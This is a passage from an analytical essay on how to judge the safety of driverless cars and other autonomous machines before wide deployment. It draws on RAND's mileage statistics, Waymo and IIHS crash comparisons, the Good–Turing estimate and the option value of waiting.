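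*Driving to Safety*, by Kalra and Paddock (2016), a report from the American research organisation RAND, applies the same reasoning to driverless cars. American roads saw 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that driverless cars are no deadlier, a fleet would have to cover about 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would take 12.5 years. Ten thousand cars could do it in under seven weeks, but the public would be sharing the road with them before their safety was proven. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) acknowledges that it could be impossible to measure the cars' safety accurately until very many are in use.

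A fleet that never kills anyone is the easiest case. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how far imperfect cars would have to drive:

| What the test must show with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cars are no worse than people, if they have no such events at all | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| The cars' rate to within 20%, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
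| The cars are better than people, if they are really 20% better | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

The mileage in the last row gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. With only 5 billion miles, the chance would be 50%.

*Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) objects that RAND and others relied on the bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. Kalra and Paddock calculated the 275 million miles without the bell curve, so the objection does not affect that figure. It hardly affects the 11 billion, because the cars would have about 100 deaths over that distance. But the objection holds for much safer cars. For cars 80% safer than human drivers, Kalra and Paddock's formula gives about 177 million miles, which cannot be right, since even cars that never killed anyone would need 275 million.

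Kalra and Paddock conclude that test-driving alone cannot establish before launch how often autonomous cars will kill or injure people. It seems able to establish only the crash rate, and even that may take years. They recommend adding simulations, track tests and pilot studies, though they expect some uncertainty to remain. All their figures assume that each mile is an independent trial of the same machine under the same conditions. Software updates change the machine, new cities change the conditions, and earlier test miles may give no sign of a failure that affects many cars at once.

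### Estimating what testers have not yet seen

The 3/n rule applies to a harm that somebody has named. Testers can also estimate how often they will meet something of a kind they have never seen. The statistician I. J. Good published a method for this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing, with whom he had worked on breaking German codes. The Good–Turing estimate is:

chance that the next event is of a new kind ≈ number of kinds seen exactly once / number of all events

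An event that is the only one of its kind in a log would be new to someone who had read only the rest of the log. If 25 of the 10,000 unusual road events in a log are the only ones of their kind, the chance that the next event is of a new kind is therefore about 0.25%.

The estimate works well for the hypothetical car with 20 common and 2,000 rare kinds of hazardous scenario. A million miles of testing would produce about 200 encounters with common kinds and 20 with rare kinds, and nearly all of the rare kinds encountered would be seen only once. The estimate is 20/220, or 9%, which matches the share of hazardous encounters that would remain after the developers fixed everything they had found.

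Good and Turing's method counts events but does not measure their severity. The next new kind of event could be a sofa in the road or a person under the car. The estimate also depends on how analysts sort the log. If they split "stopped school bus" into sun, rain and dusk, more kinds will appear only once and the estimate will rise. The estimate applies only to conditions like those in the log, so Waymo could have learned little about floods in San Antonio from its early years in Phoenix. The method also requires the company to keep a log, which Gruendel says Figure did not do for near misses.

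### The argument for deploying early

If testing cannot settle the question, a government could insist on a wide margin of safety before it allows the cars on sale. Kalra and another RAND researcher, David Groves, argued in 2017 that this would cost lives. Their argument has four premises:

1. A policy should aim for the fewest road deaths over several decades, whether a person or a machine was driving.
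2. The cars are already slightly safer than the average human driver when they go on sale.
3. They improve mainly by driving many miles in varied conditions, so they improve faster once many people use them.
4. The public goes on accepting them despite the deaths they cause.

It follows that cars which are slightly safer than people, deployed early, will save more lives than much better cars deployed late.

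*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017) describes a model that calculates yearly road deaths with and without driverless cars. The user enters assumptions about how fast travel grows, how much safer ordinary cars become, when driverless cars arrive and how quickly they spread, how they affect demand for travel, how safe they are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade them. The model shows what would follow from these assumptions but does not predict which of them will hold.

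RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) compares two of the 500 futures that they examined:

| | Early | Late |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at that time, compared with human drivers | 10% better | Nearly perfect |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

*The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves's main report, compared deploying self-driving cars once they are 10% better than human drivers with waiting until they are 75% or 90% better. Waiting did not save more lives in the long term in any of the scenarios. At best, it saved about as many, if the cars could improve quickly without wide deployment, which Kalra and Groves thought implausible.

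Most of the gain depends on that judgement. If cars that are 10% safer than human drivers did a tenth of American driving, they would prevent about 1% of road deaths, or roughly 370 a year at the 2016 level. The early policy saves so many more lives because its cars are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035, five years before the late policy's cars go on sale. If developers could reach that level with small test fleets, the early policy would lose most of its advantage.

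Kalra's earlier work poses a problem for the second premise. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, showing that the cars' death rate is 10% lower than human drivers' would take about 51 billion miles of driving, or more than 2,000 years for a fleet of 100. A regulator who adopted the 10% threshold would have no direct way to tell whether a car had met it. An unlisted harm that raised the cars' death rate by a ninth would also cancel the whole 10% improvement. Kalra acknowledged the measurement problem in RAND's article, saying that researchers would be "really onto something" once they could measure safety before wide use.

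Kalra and Groves qualify the fourth premise most. They warn that a backlash against even a relatively safe car could stop the industry, which might lead to the most deaths of all. China's freeze on permits after the Wuhan stoppage suggests how this could begin. But even if only the early policy risked a backlash, and the backlash wiped out its entire benefit, the late policy would do better only if the chance of a backlash exceeded 47% (1 − 580,000/1,100,000). Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017) quotes the report's suggestion that a "middle ground" between the thresholds may save the most lives.

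RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of Nuro, a start-up developing driverless vehicles, and said this did not influence the work. The report went through peer review and lists the model's inputs, so a sceptic can change the assumptions.

### Waymo's crash record

When Kalra and Groves wrote, nobody had a long record of cars driving without people at the wheel. By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles that way. Waymo compares the crash reports it must file with NHTSA to police records of human drivers' crashes in the same cities. It reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury, 93% fewer that injured a pedestrian, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or a death. The 95% figure is based on about three crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Because three is such a small count, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 85% and 99%, even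 if chance is the only source of error.

Waymo did this analysis itself, but it publishes the report numbers so that others can repeat it. Its choices do not all favour the company. It raises the injury rate for human drivers because about a third of injury crashes go unreported, but makes no such correction for serious injuries. The adjustment for where in each city its cars drive may be the least certain step. With that adjustment, human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.95 in Phoenix, so an error in it could noticeably change the result.

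The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in a study not yet published in a journal. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) counted only crashes that a reasonable person would report to the police. According to Smart Cities Dive, Waymo's cars had 1.28 of these crashes per million miles from 2021 to 2024, against 4.06 for human drivers, which is 68% lower. ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* adds that the rate of crashes with injuries was 81% lower, close to Waymo's own figure.

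The IIHS researchers had to judge which crashes were serious enough to report, and kept only 22% of the 736 federal reports on automated vehicles. Even if they had kept twice as many of Waymo's reports, its crash rate would still be 37% lower than the human rate. Waymo's rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35% lower in San Francisco, and it was 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. The study relied on mileage data that Waymo supplied voluntarily, and other companies do not have to disclose theirs. In *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), IIHS president David Harkey says that the cars are safer "on a limited scale".

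The evidence on deaths is much weaker. Waymo counts fatal crashes together with serious injuries, and its human benchmark excludes freeways, where speeds are higher. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts also note that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. At the national rate in Kalra and Paddock's report, human drivers would have had about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate would still have a 21% chance of one death or none over that distance.

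Waymo also can't apply the 3/n rule to its nearly 275 million miles, because the rule assumes no deaths and its cars have been in fatal crashes. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, one of them an empty Waymo, and a person in another vehicle died. After one death, the upper bound rises from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so a fleet would need about 435 million miles to show that its death rate is no higher than the human rate. The count includes deaths that the driverless car did nothing to cause, and so does the human rate. Cars that cause far fewer serious injuries will probably also cause fewer deaths, since similar crashes lead to both, but that inference doesn't cover a faulty update that disables the brakes of a whole fleet.

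Crash rates would not have revealed Waymo's trouble with school buses, which NHTSA began to investigate because of one video. Jonathan Adkins, who heads an association of American state road safety offices, said in a statement quoted by Smart Cities Dive that people should judge the cars by data from millions of miles and not by "a single viral video". He is right about ordinary crashes, but not about problems like this one.

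Waymo's record also weakens the third premise of the argument for deploying early. The company reached these crash rates with a few thousand cars that it owned and could recall to a depot. Its total driverless mileage is less than a ten-thousandth of what Americans drive in a year. Such a large improvement evidently did not require selling driverless cars to millions of people. It may still have required driving without anyone at the wheel, so the record does not support keeping the cars on test tracks.

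### What waiting is worth

In a 1974 paper on preserving the environment, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher examined irreversible decisions, such as building on a wild valley. They showed that if better information may arrive later, keeping the choice open has a value of its own, even for someone who does not mind taking risks.

The same reasoning applies to a machine that would bring a benefit of 10 in each of two periods but has a 20% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 80. A study lasting one period would reveal whether the loss will happen. The company can deploy now or do the study first:

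deploy now: 10 + 10 − 0.2 × 80 = 4

wait: 0 + 0.8 × 10 = 8

Waiting gives up the first period's benefit but is still worth twice as much as deploying immediately, because the company deploys only if the machine turns out to be safe. Deploying immediately also has a positive expected value, so a manager who checked only for that would launch too early. In this example, waiting is the better choice whenever the chance of the loss is above one in seven.

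The result depends on how good the study is. If the study has a chance *d* of detecting the harm, and the company deploys whenever the study finds nothing, waiting is worth:

8 − 14 × (1 − d)

In that case, waiting is better than deploying now only if *d* is above 71%. If the study can't detect the harm at all, the company loses a period's benefit and learns nothing, so waiting and then deploying is worth −6.

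Supporters of early deployment can reasonably object that *d* is low for many harms, since some become clear only in use, as Dana and colleagues expect. Laboratory tests can measure how hard a robot hits, but they cannot easily reveal that parents will leave a child alone with it. Kalra and Groves assume that developers learn mostly from deployment, while Arrow and Fisher's argument is strongest when developers can learn without it, so which argument applies depends on the harm. Uber could have found on its own track that its software discarded a pedestrian's past positions, so it had little to gain by learning this in Tempe. San Francisco's queue for remote assistance was harder to reproduce on a track, although simulating a blackout might have revealed it.

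Delay can also save money by letting developers correct errors before release, which the example omits. Bliss and colleagues cite a 2002 US government study that found that correcting a software error after release costs 30 times as much as correcting it in the design phase. The figure is old, and it now applies less to software that a company can update overnight than to hardware such as a humanoid robot's unsafe base.

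### Starting with a small fleet

A company can try to get the benefits of both approaches by deploying a few machines, watching them, and expanding only if the results are good. In the example above, it could deploy a tenth of the machines in the first period. In the table, the company is assumed to abandon the machine if it discovers the harm and to deploy in full otherwise.

| First period | Expected value |
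|---|---|
| Full deployment | 4 |
| Study that is certain to detect the harm | 8 |
| Study that cannot detect the harm | −6 |
| Small fleet that reveals the harm and causes a tenth of the loss | 7.4 |
| Small fleet, but a single machine can cause the whole loss | −7 |
| Small fleet, but the harm appears only in a full fleet | −5 |

Deploying a small fleet first is almost as good as doing a perfect study first when the harm grows with the number of machines and shows up early, as with most ordinary crashes. Each crash is irreversible for the person it injures, but a fleet of 50 cars will injure far fewer people than a fleet of 5,000 before the company learns of the problem.

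The compromise of starting with a small fleet fails if a single machine can cause the whole disaster, for example a laboratory robot that releases a dangerous virus. A small fleet then reduces the chance of disaster only if each extra machine adds to that chance. If the cause is a design flaw that the first machine will trigger, starting small offers no protection, and the company has to learn from simulations or tests in a sealed building instead.

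A small trial also fails to reveal harms that arise only in a large fleet. Fifty robotaxis could not have produced the backlog in San Francisco, however long they drove. A company can partly get around this by simulating a larger fleet or deliberately overloading its remote assistants, but only for shared failures it has thought of. A successful trial could even make matters worse by giving managers confidence in a fleet size they have never tested.

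The 3/n rule can help a company decide how fast to expand. If a fleet has driven *n* miles without a serious injury and will drive *m* more in the next stage, the expected number of serious injuries in that stage is at most about 3 × m/n, with 95% confidence. A company that has driven one million miles without a serious injury and plans a stage of ten million therefore can't rule out an expected 30. If the next stage is one million miles, the limit is three. The rule assumes that accidents are independent and conditions stay similar, so a company that expands into a snowy city has to start again with a low *n*.

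Kalra and Paddock recommend combining pilot studies with "adaptive regulation", in which a government plans from the outset to collect evidence, review it on fixed dates and change the safety requirements. Dana and colleagues also favour running many small experiments and learning from them systematically. Both proposals depend on someone being willing to stop, and Waymo was unwilling to when Austin's schools asked. A permit could avoid such disputes by stating in advance how many violations would suspend the service.

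Stopping a deployment becomes harder as the fleet grows, even if the machines have done no lasting damage. A city that has cut its night buses because people use robotaxis can't easily withdraw the robotaxis. People near a trial also bear risks they did not choose. Kalra and Paddock suggest that developers, insurers, governments and consumers share the liability for pilots. This may make pilots easier to arrange, but it would also weaken the developer's incentive to prevent accidents.

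### The precautionary principle

The best-known rule for deciding under this kind of uncertainty is the precautionary principle. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that where there is a threat of serious or irreversible environmental damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against it. In 1998, scientists and campaigners at Wingspread in Wisconsin drew up a stronger version, which puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity.

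Critics argue that the precautionary principle leaves out the harms of delay. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that the strong version forbids every option, because doing nothing carries risks too. According to RAND, Mark Rosekind, then head of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, asked at a 2016 symposium how many people might die while the public waited for perfect self-driving cars. More than 37,000 people died on American roads that year, about 100 a day.

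This charge succeeds against the strong version. A company that had to prove its cars no deadlier than human drivers before deploying any would need to drive them 275 million miles without a death, which it could not realistically do without deploying them. The cars would never be allowed on the road, while people would keep driving without having to prove anything similar. People's aversion to machines could easily make such a rule popular.

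The Rio version is more defensible. It calls for cost-effective measures, so the people applying it must count a measure's disadvantages, including any lives lost through delay. It also gives special weight to irreversible damage, as Arrow and Fisher do. But a death that a better driver would have prevented is as irreversible as one that a robot causes, so irreversibility favours waiting only when further study has a good chance of revealing a possible loss much larger than the loss from each year of delay.

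Delaying driverless cars could lead to thousands of additional deaths a year. Most other autonomous systems have no comparable benefit. If a household robot is released a year late, its buyers do their own laundry for another year, although someone who can't dress without help may lose much more. A regulator could reasonably demand stronger evidence from the maker of a laundry robot than from a robotaxi company, even if both machines had the same estimated chance of killing someone.
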